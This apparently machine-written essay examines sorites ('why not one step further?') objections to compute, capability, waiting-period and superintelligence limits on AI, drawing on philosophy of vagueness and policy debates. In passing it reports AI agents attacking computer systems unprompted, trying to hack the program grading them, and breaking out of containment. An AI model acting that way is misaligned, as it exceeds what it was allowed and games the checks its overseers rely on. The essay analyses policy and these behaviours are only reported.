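# "Why Not One Step Further?": Sorites Arguments Against Drawing a Line on AI Development

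## The objection and the lines it is aimed at

A sorites argument goes from a clear case to an absurd conclusion by many steps, each too small to seem to matter. Philosophers have known the form since antiquity, and their usual examples are heaps and baldness. It also comes up in law and politics when somebody proposes a cutoff on a continuous scale. Proposals to limit the development of artificial intelligence (AI) set cutoffs of this kind.

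In a typical exchange, one person proposes that no company may train an AI model with more than a certain amount of computing. Another asks why the law should treat a model trained with 1% more any differently. The first person admits that the extra 1% would almost certainly not make the model dangerous. The second concludes that the limit is arbitrary and that there is no good reason to have it.

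The objection is awkward to answer because the admission is correct. People who hear the objection tend either to give up the limit or to defend its exact number, which is usually the limit's weakest part.

### The heap

Historians usually credit the original puzzle to Eubulides, a Greek philosopher of the fourth century BC, though nobody knows whether he invented it. The name comes from *soros*, the Greek for "heap". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) gives the early form as a series of questions. Is one grain of wheat a heap? Are two? The other person answers no at first, but as the questioner keeps adding grains, they eventually have to admit to a heap. The last question is where to draw the line. The Skeptics later used the puzzle to argue against the Stoics' claims to knowledge.

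The trouble arises because "heap" is a vague term, meaning that it has clear cases, clear non-cases and no evident boundary between them. A million grains make a heap and one grain does not, but the word neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply to the borderline cases in between. "Tall", "old" and "bald" are also vague, and so is "dangerous model". A spam filter is clearly not a dangerous model, and a system that could break into any computer network and resist every attempt to shut it down clearly is one. Informed people hesitate over many of the systems in between. Philosophers dispute whether a vague term has an exact boundary that nobody can find or no exact boundary at all. Vague words are still useful, and people call things tall or old every day without running into paradox.

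A sorites argument has three parts: a clear starting case, a step premise and an absurd conclusion. The step premise is the claim that if one case in the series has a property, the next case has it too. To build one for AI, start with a small, harmless model that took 10²⁰ arithmetic operations to train. Call it model 0, and let each later model in the series take 1% more operations than the one before. The argument then runs:

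1. Model 0 is safe to build.
2. For every number *n*, if model *n* is safe to build, then model *n* + 1 is safe to build.
3. Therefore every model in the series is safe to build.

Increasing the computing by one percent 232 times multiplies it slightly more than tenfold, and about 2,300 such steps lead from 10²⁰ operations to 10³⁰, a training run ten billion times as large. Anyone who grants the first two lines has to accept that any model trained with 10³⁰ operations or more is safe, without knowing anything else about it.

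The 2018 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry lists three conditions for a true sorites paradox: the cases must be ordered along a dimension that decides whether the word applies, neighboring cases must differ only slightly, and the word must be true of the first case and false of the last. A heap of wheat meets all three easily, but AI meets them less well. The amount of computing that goes into a model only partly decides how dangerous it is. And the conclusion that no model is dangerous to build is absurd only to someone who thinks a model far enough up the series would be. Someone who thinks no model could be dangerous will accept the conclusion. With that person, the argument is about whether AI is dangerous at all, and discussing 1% steps distracts from that question.

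### Forward and backward

The puzzle works just as well in reverse, taking grains away. If a million grains make a heap, and removing one grain from a heap always leaves a heap, then a single grain is a heap. Ancient writers knew that sorites arguments come in pairs like this.

In debates about AI, the familiar form of the argument runs forward, claiming that one more step cannot matter, so development should continue. The argument can also run backward. If this step is dangerous, so was the last one, and the one before that, so development should have stopped long ago. Both directions rest on the same step premise. If the safety of model *n* guarantees the safety of model *n* + 1, then whenever model *n* + 1 is dangerous, model *n* was dangerous already. Given a harmless model at the bottom of the series, it follows that no model is dangerous. Given a dangerous model at the top, it follows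 that every model is dangerous, even the harmless first one.

So the step premise by itself favors neither building nor stopping. The conclusion depends on which end the speaker starts from, and someone who argues in only one direction needs to give a reason for not arguing in the other.

The backward version is especially awkward for people who accepted earlier models and now want to slow down, such as Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) calls for pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities without necessarily halting it. Yet he also thinks that the 2023 calls for a pause or slowdown made little sense. A critic can fairly ask which model in between made the difference. Amodei doesn't name one, but compares the two ends. He argues that the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world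 or carry out serious deception or cyberattacks, so studying them for longer would have taught researchers little about controlling dangerous ones, whereas current models are "an almost endless gold mine of insight". This is a reasonable kind of answer, since one can know that ten grains are not a heap and that a million are without knowing where the change comes. But comparing the two ends cannot settle whether 2025 would have been a better year to slow down than 2026.

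Not everyone finds "you should have stopped long ago" absurd. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, notes that watchdogs have urged the industry to slow down for years. Some of them would say that the backward argument proves them right. But it proves too much to support them, because when carried back through every earlier step it also condemns spam filters, which hardly anyone wants to ban.

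### Four kinds of line

The proposals that attract the objection differ a good deal in what they measure and in what happens when somebody crosses the line. Several use a threshold, a point on a measured scale at which a rule begins to apply. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes the mechanism as a simple decision rule in which officials compare some quantity with a set value and apply more scrutiny to whoever is above it. That scrutiny can mean a duty to file reports, which is much milder than a ban, and the 1% question has less force when this duty is all that changes at the line.

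A compute threshold is set in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. American and European governments have used such thresholds, mostly because compute is easy to count and a developer can estimate it before training starts. Compute serves as a measurable proxy for the danger that concerns lawmakers.

A capability threshold depends on what a model can do, such as giving serious help with a cyberattack. Ortutay reports a version from Amodei that would block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capabilities "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". Under such a rule, a model that is over the line this year might be acceptable next year with better safeguards.

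Other proposals would ban an outcome, most often superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities in all areas. In *Stop!*, Ralston (2026) pleads with developers not to create AI that rapidly improves itself, because this could produce models too powerful for anyone to understand, test or control. Ralston would still allow specialized systems such as self-driving cars. A line like this has no numerical threshold, so the rule itself contains the vague term.

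A waiting period is a required delay before a new model may be used for a stated purpose. It limits the speed of development but sets no ceiling on capability. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants legislation to include speed limits on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable ones. He suggests an initial delay of perhaps 60 to 90 days before developers may use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones, in a passage that Lifland (2026) quotes at length in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day version on itself, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026).

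An objector can find a small step past any of these lines. For a compute threshold, the step is 1% more FLOP, and for a capability threshold, it is one more correct answer on the test. If the line is a ban on superintelligence, the objector can ask about a model that falls just short of it. If it is a waiting period, they can ask why the delay should be 60 days when 59 would do. The words "significantly more capable" create a less obvious problem, because a developer could improve a model a little at a time and argue each time that the change was not significant.

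### Why AI invites the objection

Some technologies have natural breaks. For example, a country has either tested a nuclear weapon or it has not. AI has few such breaks. Bommasani and colleagues write that thresholds are often necessary but imperfect, in part because they set discrete boundaries while most risks vary continuously.

Computing is the plainest case, because it is simply a number. Nothing happens inside a computer when a training run passes a round figure.

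Capability also grows by degrees, at least on common measures. One of these is the length of the software tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they would take a person. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives figures of about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, an hour and a half for Claude Sonnet 3.7 a year later, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that. The length has been doubling roughly every four months. At that rate it grows by 1% in less than two days, and it would be odd to say that AI became dangerous in so short a time.

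Even people who want a line on capability tend to describe a region. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI has proposed common limits for developers, to be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but…*). He expects further transformative capabilities when the logarithm of perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.7, but does not know what they will be. This range gives no reason to draw the line at 0.69 rather than 0.691.

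The automation of AI research is the third thing that increases gradually. According to Anthropic, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code added to the company's codebase before February 2025, and more than 80% by May 2026. Staff went from copying short snippets out of a chatbot, to letting a model edit whole files, to handing over hours of work at a time, and none of these changes alone put the models in charge. In the passage that Lifland quotes, Amodei complains that people treat recursive self-improvement as binary when it covers a broad spectrum. At one end are things that companies have done for years, such as having a model write code to filter data. At the other, a model would build its successor with no human involvement or understanding, and that successor would build the next. Amodei thinks it would be dangerous for any company to go that far. He asks for "a principled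 way to draw a line somewhere between these extremes", and his waiting period is an attempt to provide one.

But progress looks smooth partly because of how it is graphed. Models do not arrive in 1% steps. Of the three Claude models in Anthropic's example, the second can manage tasks about 22 times as long as the first, and the third about eight times as long as the second. These steps are much larger than the ones a sorites argument relies on. The objection is stronger against limits on computing, because a developer can choose to train a model 1% above or below a limit. With limits on capability, the model just past the line is usually hypothetical, so it is useful to ask how large the next real step would be.

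### What "arbitrary" means

When the objector calls a line arbitrary, this can mean either that a nearby point would have worked as well or that there is no reason to draw a line in this region. People switch between the two meanings without noticing, and the opening exchange depends on their doing so.

Bommasani and colleagues mention the American legal limit on lead in products for young children, which is 100 parts per million in any accessible part. No child would be noticeably worse off at 101, and lawmakers could have chosen 95 or 110 with much the same effect. The limit is arbitrary in that sense. But lead is poisonous and small children put toys in their mouths, which is an excellent reason to have a low limit. A manufacturer could show that the 101st part does no harm without giving any reason to reject the law.

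The charge of arbitrariness does succeed against a rule that applied only to AI developers with more than a certain number of employees, and the rule's defenders should give it up. Bommasani and colleagues advise against such thresholds. Small firms can build influential and potentially risky models, as the Chinese company DeepSeek has done, while a headcount rule could cover huge companies from other industries that are only experimenting with AI. If the purpose is to catch dangerous models, moving the number up or down will not help much, because there is no good reason to draw a line anywhere on that scale.

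In the opening exchange, the objector establishes that a model 1% larger would be about as safe. That shows only that a nearby limit would have done as well, which the person proposing the limit had already conceded and which is true of almost every limit on a smooth scale. Showing that there is no reason for a limit in that region requires different evidence, which sometimes exists. Bommasani and colleagues point out that training compute has limited power to predict risk, partly because it leaves out how companies distribute models and how people adopt them, and they advise against relying on it alone. This is a serious complaint about compute thresholds, but it applies as much to a model a hundred times over the limit as to one that is 1% over, so an objector who has it in mind would do better to make it directly, without the 1% comparison.

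## Working out which version of the objection is being made

"Why not one step further?" can express at least six different objections, and an answer to one may not address the others. Suppose a legislator proposes to ban training runs above a certain size, and a critic asks why a run 1% larger should be illegal. The legislator explains where the number came from. But the critic may fear that later governments will keep lowering it until it covers ordinary software, and the legislator's explanation doesn't address that fear.

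### Six versions

The table gives each version in words a critic might use, the premise it relies on, and a question that makes the premise explicit.

| Version | What it assumes | What to ask |
|---|---|---|
| **No boundary.** "Nobody can say where dangerous models begin, so there is no real difference." | Two kinds of thing differ only if an exact point separates them. | Do the two ends of the scale differ? |
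| **Exact point.** "Why this number and not a slightly higher one?" | A rule needs a reason for its exact number, as well as for having a number in that region. | Would you accept the rule if the number moved a little? |
| **Small harm.** "One more model like this adds almost nothing." | People should judge each step alone, against whatever already exists. | What happens after a hundred steps of this size? |
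| **Earlier technology.** "By that logic we would have stopped the printing press." | The reason for stopping now applied equally then, and stopping then would have been a mistake. | What is different this time, and does the reason for the line depend on it? |
| **Moving line.** "Wherever you draw it, it won't stay there." | Whoever accepts this line will be unable to resist the next change to it. | Who would move it, and how? |
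| **No definition.** "You can't even say what superintelligence is." | Nobody can regulate a thing without first defining it exactly. | What do you need the definition for? |

A quick way to start telling the versions apart is to offer to move the line. If a critic would accept the same ban with a computing limit 10% higher, they object only to the exact limit, and the two sides can bargain. If a critic would accept a ban only at a thousand times the limit, they agree that there should be a line but disagree about where the danger starts, so the two sides need to compare evidence about models.

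If the objector would reject any number, it helps to ask whether any model, however capable, would be too dangerous to build. If they say no, the dispute is about how dangerous models could be, not about drawing lines. If they say yes but still reject every line, they must have another reason, and the other rows of the table cover the usual ones.

Critics often hold several of these objections at once and move between them during a conversation. They may do this in good faith, but each objection needs its own answer. For example, a line may hold even if the number could have been different, but a defender who shows that it would hold still has to give a reason for putting it there.

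### Aaronson's four questions

People often make several versions of the objection at once. In March 2023, an open letter called for a six-month moratorium on the further scaling of AI models such as GPT. More than a thousand people signed it, including Elon Musk and the AI researchers Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist who was spending that year at OpenAI working on AI safety, asked the signers four questions in *If AI scaling is to be shut down, let it be*.

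He first raised the earlier-technology version, asking whether their rationale would have applied to almost any new technology, such as the printing press, radio, airplanes or the internet. He then asked why the pause should last six months, and not six weeks or six years. Six years is 52 times as long as six weeks, so he was asking for a reason to choose any length in that range, rather than complaining about the exact point. Anyone who proposes a pause should give such a reason.

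His third question was how anyone would ever know that it was safe to resume, and why the precautionary principle would not apply forever. This is a worry about a moving line, since a temporary halt might become permanent. In his fourth question, he challenged signatories who had mocked GPT as unimpressive until about a week earlier and now called it an existential danger. This objection is about the consistency of particular people, so a signatory who had never mocked GPT could ignore it.

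One of Aaronson's colleagues, who had signed, gave him a reason for the six months. Academics had written papers on the safety of ChatGPT, and a few months later OpenAI released GPT-4 and made them obsolete. Aaronson joked that six months was just enough time to get papers into conferences. But the colleague had given the right kind of answer, because he tied the length of the pause to a task. Alexis Hunt gave a better one in a comment under Aaronson's post, proposing 18 months so that a government would have enough time to work out a response but would still be forced to finish. Hunt added that too short a deadline would need an extension, and that after one extension it is hard to justify refusing another.

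Aaronson thought that one group could easily answer all four questions. This group, the followers of Eliezer Yudkowsky, wanted to shut down AI scaling entirely until researchers had worked out how to make AI safe. They held that AI differs from every earlier technology because it could become to humans what humans are to orangutans. They thought six months was far too short but better than nothing, and that scaling could resume when researchers understood their models well enough to explain mathematically why the models wouldn't do anything bad. They found GPT-4 terrifying because it was so impressive. Aaronson granted that all this was consistent, but he did not sign because he saw too many gaps in the story that led from training GPT-5 to the death of everyone on Earth.

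### The printing press and the 1990s

The earlier-technology version is a respectable argument. The objector takes someone's reason for stopping AI and names an earlier technology that the same reason would have justified stopping. If stopping that technology would have been a mistake, the reason is not good enough. Aaronson paraphrased the signatories as reasoning that nobody knows the implications yet and terrible people will probably misuse the technology, so the responsible course is to wait. The same reasoning would have justified stopping the printing press. Anyone with no better reason should either give this one up or say openly, as Aaronson invited them to, that Europe ought to have paused its presses to avert the wars of religion.

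The strength of the objection depends on which earlier technology the critic picks. Some bans on research have few critics. *What could a policy banning AGI look like?* (tsvibt, 2024) mentions recombinant DNA, cloning and gain-of-function research, which alters viruses or other organisms to give them new abilities. Few people would reject an argument for stopping AI because it would also have stopped human cloning. So the critic needs a technology that resembles AI in the way that worries people, and the printing press is a poor match for the worry that humans will lose control of what they have built.

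Computing itself is a closer match. *Why I'm not doing PauseAI*, a LessWrong forum essay written before GPT-5, remarks that one could have argued for "PauseCompute" in the 1990s. A pause then would have deprived the world of everything that computers have brought since. It would also have achieved little for safety, because researchers would have had no relevant system to work on. Nobody studying safety in the 1990s would have focused on large language models.

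The same essay concedes that developers should probably stop or pause if models start to approach dangerous capabilities and safety knowledge is not good enough. But the writer thought this point was very far away. The writer considered agency, the ability to do things in the world, "by far" the most dangerous capability an AI could have, and believed language models would never get it. As a test, the essay proposes asking a model to download, install and learn the graphics program Blender and then make a sphere. The writer was fairly sure that no future GPT would manage this, and counted it as perhaps 1% of what an AI would need to threaten human existence.

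These predictions have held up badly. By September 2026 Amodei was writing about a swarm of OpenAI's agents that had attacked computer systems without being asked to, including those of the company Hugging Face, and had tried to hack the program that was grading them. The essay's rule about when to pause may still be right, but someone who holds it now has much more reason than the essay's writer did to think the time to pause is near.

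### Why now and not in 2023

Amodei answers "why not earlier?" by saying that researchers can learn far more from current models than they could from those of 2023. This answer depends on what a slowdown is for. In his view, the question about the 2023 proposals was always what anyone would do with the extra time. He compares alignment research on the models of that time to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He believes that if slowing down now gave researchers even a year or two more before models reach critical levels of capability, they could use the time to make a serious failure much less likely.

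An answer like this works only if it names something that is true now, was not true in the earlier case, and matters to the reason for slowing down. Newer models run on newer chips, for instance, but that doesn't affect whether a delay would do any good. Amodei's difference does, because extra research time helps little when there is nothing useful to study. He has an obvious interest in the view that 2023 was too early, since his company kept building models in the meantime, but readers can check the claim by asking how much safety research on 2023 models still applies to current ones.

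The reply distinguishes the AI of 2026 from the AI of 2023, but it does not distinguish AI from the printing press, which also gave scholars plenty to study. Amodei needs a different fact for that comparison, and the incident with OpenAI's agents provides one, because the agents chose their own targets and no printing press has ever done so. The reply also leaves room for a new version of the objection. If researchers learn more from this year's models than they did from those of 2023, they will presumably learn even more from next year's, so why not wait?

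His answer has to be that waiting is becoming too dangerous. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. So his case for slowing down now depends on how much researchers can learn from current models and how soon more capable ones could do great damage. A critic could accept his estimate of the first and doubt his estimate of the second. His case also doesn't support stopping altogether. In his November essay Amodei still calls a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because he thinks authoritarian states might build AI first, the benefits are great and safe AI is possible.

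The economist Robin Hanson thinks people find relevant differences too easily. *This Time Is Always Different* observes that almost every big change of the last few centuries was unprecedented on some measure. Hanson says regions that blocked such changes have fared badly on average, so he wants concrete reasons to expect AI to be unusually harmful, beyond its being smarter or faster than what came before. This is a fair demand, and it rules out many vague claims that AI is unlike anything in history. But Hanson cites no cases to support the track record his argument depends on. Agents that attack targets of their own choosing are also a concrete reason, though so far a modest one, since by Amodei's account the attacks hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage.

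Hanson also argues that people would learn little during a pause, because most of what they know about AI comes from experience with it. He and Amodei disagree directly on this point. People could still use and study existing models during a halt to training new ones, so Hanson is right only if they have little left to learn from those models.

Some critics deny that any difference could be big enough. *AI Risks Are Not Fundamentally Unique*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares pausing AI today to pausing electricity in 1880 and argues that AI will eventually drive nearly all economic growth, so stopping it would amount to stopping technology in general. This is a strong argument against a permanent ban but a weak one against a delay of 60 or 90 days. The post also responds to the claim that AI is special because it could end the human species. It replies that farming destroyed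 the world of many hunter-gatherers, yet people today are glad it spread. The writer expects humans and AIs to coexist peacefully but is willing to risk losing the familiar world in exchange for progress. Someone who thinks human extinction would be far worse than the loss of a way of life can point to that as a relevant difference, and facts about 2023 or 1880 will not settle this disagreement because it is about values.

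People also disagree about Aaronson's question of when to resume. Hanson says that committees with the power to block a change have typically blocked it indefinitely. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, finds the fear of an indefinite pause hard to understand. She argues that if AI is as valuable as its supporters think, people are unlikely to forget about it, and today's decision-makers need not distrust later ones so much that they refuse to pause at all. A defender can avoid much of this dispute by saying in advance what would end the pause.

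Critics can also say in advance what would change their minds. In 2023 Aaronson wrote that one major human tragedy caused by a generative AI model might persuade him to support a slowdown. By August 2026 he had seen no such tragedy. But a month later, in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalled that skeptics twenty years earlier had said they would start to worry when AI agents broke out of containment and hacked websites, and when AI solved famous mathematical problems. Both had now happened. He complains about people who dismiss each new feat and ask for the next one. Since each feat goes only a little beyond the last, none seems like the moment to reconsider. This is also a sorites argument, but it is made by people who oppose drawing a line.

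### Loki's neck

In Norse myth, Loki wagers his head with a dwarf named Brokkr and loses. Loki agrees to give up his head but points out that he never wagered any part of his neck. Some of him is clearly head and some is clearly neck, but the two cannot agree where one ends and the other begins, so Brokkr leaves the head in place and stitches Loki's lips shut instead.

Loki's wager has become a name for the mistake of insisting that a term with a gray area can't be defined and therefore can't be discussed. Brokkr could have replied that anyone would agree that everything above the ears was head. But Loki was partly right, because although one can say that he owes a head without knowing where it ends, taking it requires choosing a place to cut.

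Arguments about superintelligence have the same difficulty. Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, a nonprofit that supports banning superintelligence, describes it in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026) as AI that acts entirely on its own, is far more capable than humans and could defeat the institutions that protect a country's security. Jerry Kaplan, who teaches a course at Stanford on the social and economic impact of AI, replies under the subtitle "You can't ban something that doesn't exist" in *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* (2026), published in Persuasion.

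Taken literally, the subtitle is wrong. Many countries ban human reproductive cloning, although nobody is known to have cloned a human being. tsvibt imagines a company called "Let's Build A Nuclear Bomb, Inc.", which hires scientists with the express goal of blowing up a city. The police would presumably shut it down before it had built a bomb.

Kaplan has a better argument in the body of the essay. He writes that no clear test separates current systems from superintelligent ones, or research that leads toward superintelligence from research that does not. He concludes that an effective ban would have to stop all related research and take today's leading models off the market. He is partly right, because Miotti's description would not tell a developer whether next month's training run is legal. But his conclusion does not follow, because a ban can use a measurable sign well short of what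 it is meant to prevent. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) had already proposed one, a ban on developing AI above an agreed amount of computing. Critics can argue that computing is a bad proxy for danger, but developers could tell what the treaty forbids.

Kaplan's own proposals also depend on vague terms. He wants independent experts to test and approve "at least the more powerful" of the new systems, and regulation to suppress harmful uses. Someone would have to decide which systems are powerful and which uses are harmful. If the lack of an exact boundary defeats a ban on superintelligence, it defeats these proposals too.

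Kaplan's main disagreement with Miotti is about danger. He believes that computers have no goals of their own, and he thinks the program in the Hugging Face incident carried out its instructions after OpenAI had switched off its safeguards. If he is right, a ban would be pointless even with a perfect definition. Amodei sees the same events as evidence of serious misalignment. Kaplan wrote the day after the story broke, while Amodei wrote after the evaluation organization METR had published an investigation.

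### How exact a law has to be

Lawyers work with vague terms all the time. tsvibt, who disclaims any knowledge of policy, asks whether the difficulty of defining AGI (artificial general intelligence) is really a dealbreaker. Whether a killing counts as murder depends on what the killer intended and believed, which no court can observe directly. A ban that people could evade might still have some effect, because researchers generally want to publish their work and do things their society approves of.

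Katalina Hernandez, a lawyer, answers that courts can tolerate vagueness in a murder trial because society can absorb a mistake. In *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome* (2025), she criticizes proposals that define the forbidden thing as whatever could lead to human extinction. If the outcome triggers the rule, nobody will be left to enforce it. She also expects legislators to treat a ban as product safety law, with fines instead of prison. The European Union's AI Act already works this way. It prohibits several kinds of AI system, including some that manipulate people, but it does not stop a company from building them internally. Companies would then do what multinationals do with tax, she argues, and go as close to the line as they legally can.

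She would prefer to ban specific precursors, such as a model's ability to copy itself without help, and points to figures used in nuclear arms control: 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and missiles that carry 500 kilograms over 300 kilometers. The first two figures guide international inspectors and the third comes from an export-control arrangement, so none is itself a ban. But they do show that governments can agree on numerical proxies for a catastrophe they have never defined.

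Hernandez is right that a rule must take effect before the harm, but her tax example also shows a drawback of exact lines. Tax codes are full of exact figures, and companies avoid tax by studying them. An exact line helps careful companies comply, but less careful ones can use it to work out how far they can go. A precise rule may also fail to cover the right things. The 1994 US assault weapons ban listed models, features and magazines of more than ten rounds, yet it left many powerful hunting rifles legal.

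A reader told Hernandez that most proposals for an AGI ban already rely on computing or chips, and she conceded that her claim had been too broad. Others have begun to draft whole agreements. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* offers sample language for governments that want to stop anyone from building superintelligence. Its writers say they are not policymakers and present the draft as an illustration.

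How precise a definition needs to be depends on its use. To discuss whether superintelligence would be dangerous, people need only some clear cases, and demanding an exact boundary at that stage is Loki's trick. A company that decides to pause on its own needs a somewhat more precise definition. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, points out that the company can define the pause in terms of its existing teams and projects, then work with other companies and governments to strengthen the definition over time.

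If a law punishes people, developers must also be able to work out beforehand whether their plans are allowed, and inspectors must be able to reach the same answer. This is a fair demand, and a bare ban on "superintelligence" does not meet it. A capability test meets it only in part. It works if the law forbids releasing a model that can do some dangerous thing, because the company can test the model before release. But if the law forbids building such a model, testing the finished model is too late, so the law has to rely on earlier evidence, such as the size of the planned training run or test results from a partly trained version.

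## Testing the logic of the small step

Any exact line separates two nearly identical cases, and a sorites argument seems to prove that no such line can be right. Most philosophers who study the argument think it contains a mistake, but they disagree about where.

### The argument in full

Take the earlier series of models again, rising in 1% steps, but start model 0 at 10²³ FLOP and let the models be alike in everything except computing. After about 926 steps the computing has grown ten-thousandfold, so model 926 took about 10²⁷ FLOP. Let P(*n*) mean "model *n* is safe to develop without special scrutiny". The argument is then:

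1. P(0).
2. For every *n*, if P(*n*), then P(*n* + 1).
3. Therefore P(926).

The reasoning looks flawless. Setting *n* to 0 in line 2 and combining the result with line 1 gives P(1). Setting *n* to 1 and combining the result with P(1) gives P(2), and so on up to P(926). Each step uses only the rule that "A" and "if A, then B" together imply "B".

Line 2, the step premise, works backward here too. Anyone convinced that model 926 needs special scrutiny can apply the premise repeatedly down the series and conclude that model 0 does as well.

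So nobody can consistently believe that model 0 is safe, that model 926 is not, and that line 2 is true. Anyone who is sure of the first two claims has a proof that line 2 is false. But if line 2 is false, then somewhere in the series a safe model comes immediately before an unsafe one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as a version of the paradox in its own right, because competent users of a vague word seem to be both required to draw a line and forbidden to.

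We can reach much the same result without asking which models are really safe, by looking only at how somebody answers, as Dzhafarov and Dzhafarov (2015) do in *Classificatory Sorites, Probabilistic Supervenience, and Rule-Making*. Suppose an official has to say yes or no to each of the 927 models, always gives the same answer about the same model, and says yes to model 0 and no to model 926. The official must then give different answers about some pair of neighbors. An interviewer could find such a pair in ten questions by asking about the middle model, then repeating this on whichever half has different answers at its ends. Nobody who answers this way can keep a promise, however sincere, that a 1% difference would never change the verdict.

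Line 2 is also easy to confuse with a weaker claim that is true. If a model is below some limit, there is always an increase small enough to keep it below. But the size of that increase depends on how close the model is to the limit. A developer who covered half the remaining distance each time could go on forever without reaching the limit. Line 2 is the much stronger claim that a 1% step is harmless everywhere in the series, including right at the limit.

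### A boundary nobody can find

Epistemicists, of whom Timothy Williamson is the best known, say that line 2 is false. They hold that "safe" has an exact boundary, so one particular model, perhaps number 512, is the last safe one. They explain vagueness as ignorance of where such boundaries are.

Williamson explains the ignorance by arguing that this kind of knowledge needs a margin for error. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one can know that something is blue only if things very slightly different in color are blue too. If model 512 is the last safe one, a person who calls it safe is right by luck, because they would have said the same about model 513. Williamson maintains that his principle does not bring the paradox back, according to the encyclopedia's *Notes to Sorites Paradox*. If somebody *knows* that model *n* is safe, then model *n* + 1 *is* safe, but it does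 not follow that anybody knows that model *n* + 1 is safe. Without that knowledge, the principle cannot be applied again to show that model *n* + 2 is safe.

The usual objection is that nobody ever gave "safe" an exact boundary, and it is hard to see how people's loose use of the word could fix one between two models that differ by 1%. Williamson replies that a word's meaning depends on how all its speakers are disposed to use it, in a way too complicated for anyone to work out. He adds that no other philosopher can calculate a word's meaning from its use either, so it is unfair to demand this only of epistemicists.

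Critics then ask what happens in a tie, when speakers are exactly as reluctant to call model 600 safe as to call it not safe. Williamson answers that a statement is false if it is not true, so the model is not safe. But if people had instead been discussing the word "dangerous" and were equally divided, the same rule would make the model not dangerous. Unless "not safe" and "dangerous" mean different things, the answer seems to depend on which word came up first.

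Even epistemicists admit that their view is hard to believe. But of the theories of vagueness, it is the most damaging to the argument that a line must be unreal because nobody can say where it is. If epistemicism is true, we should expect not to know where the line is.

### True on every admissible line

Supervaluationists, including Kit Fine, think the use of a word leaves its boundary partly undecided. Many exact boundaries would respect all the clear cases, and these are the admissible lines. A statement is true if it is true on every admissible line and false if it is false on every one. Otherwise it is neither. (The same test can pick out policies that people with different lines all have reason to support.)

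Suppose there are 300 admissible lines, one immediately after each model from 300 to 599. "Model 100 is safe" is then true, and "model 700 is safe" is false. "Model 450 is safe" is neither, because it holds on some of the lines and fails on others. "There is a last safe model" is true, because every line has a last safe model before it. But no statement of the form "model N is the last safe model" is true, because each holds on at most one of the 300 lines. Similarly, before a raffle is drawn, it is already true that one ticket will win, although nothing has settled which.

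For a supervaluationist, the step premise (line 2) is false because it fails somewhere on every admissible line. But none of its individual instances is false. For example, "If model 450 is safe, then model 451 is safe" holds on 299 of the 300 lines. A supervaluationist can therefore reject the step premise without naming a step that fails.

Opponents complain that supervaluationists end up asserting what they set out to deny, that there is a last safe model. Supervaluationists reply that "it is true that some model is the last safe one" differs from "there is some model of which it is true that it is the last safe one", and that only the second would amount to a sharp boundary. Many people find this too clever, because ordinarily if there is a last biscuit then some particular biscuit is the last. Rosanna Keefe, another supervaluationist, concedes that the result is counterintuitive but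 argues that the theory still does better overall than its rivals. The numbers 300 and 599 are also a problem, because it is no clearer where the admissible lines begin and end than where safety does.

Some supervaluationists have added a psychological explanation, suggesting that people hear "there is a last safe model" as a claim about which models are *definitely* safe. Serchuk, Hargreaves and Zach, in *Vagueness, Logic and Use*, tested a general form of this idea on 350 undergraduates in Calgary. They told one group that Susan was somewhere between clearly rich and clearly not rich, and asked about the sentences "Susan is rich" and "Susan is definitely rich". Only 39% of that group gave the same answer to both, and only 24% did in the other group, which judged the word "heavy". So people do not generally mix up a word with its "definitely" version. The test does not refute Keefe's narrower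 suggestion, which was about sentences like "either it is red or it is not".

### Premises that are almost true

Degree theorists hold that truth comes in amounts between 0 and 1. As models get larger, "this model is safe" gradually becomes less true.

In the usual version, a conditional falls short of complete truth by the amount of truth lost between its first half and its second. Suppose the truth of "model *n* is safe" falls evenly from 1 at model 0 to 0 at model 926. Truth drops by 1/926 at each step, so every conditional in the argument is about 0.999 true, and people unsurprisingly accept each one. But the argument needs 926 of them, and the losses add up to 1, so the conclusion is completely false. The decline doesn't have to be even. If it all took place between models 300 and 600, the conditionals in that stretch would be about 0.997 true and the others completely true, and the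 conclusion would still be false.

This is probably the most natural reply in conversation, because the speaker can agree with the objector that each step makes almost no difference while maintaining that it still makes some.

The numbers are the weak point, because it is not obvious what it means for a sentence to be 0.43 true, or why it should be 0.43 and not 0.44. Dominic Hyde, who uses a logic of this kind, treats the numbers as a formal device and does not claim that truth itself has degrees. Others defend degrees of truth, arguing that if one man is balder than another, it is truer to call the first man bald.

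A second difficulty concerns wording. In ordinary logic, "if model *n* is safe, so is model *n* + 1" is equivalent to "it is not the case that model *n* is safe and model *n* + 1 is not". In the standard logic of degrees, the first is always nearly true, but the second's degree of truth drops to about 0.5 in the middle of the series. Brian Weatherson argued that people find the second wording more convincing than the first, which would be a problem for anyone who explains the paradox's appeal by how close its premises are to the truth.

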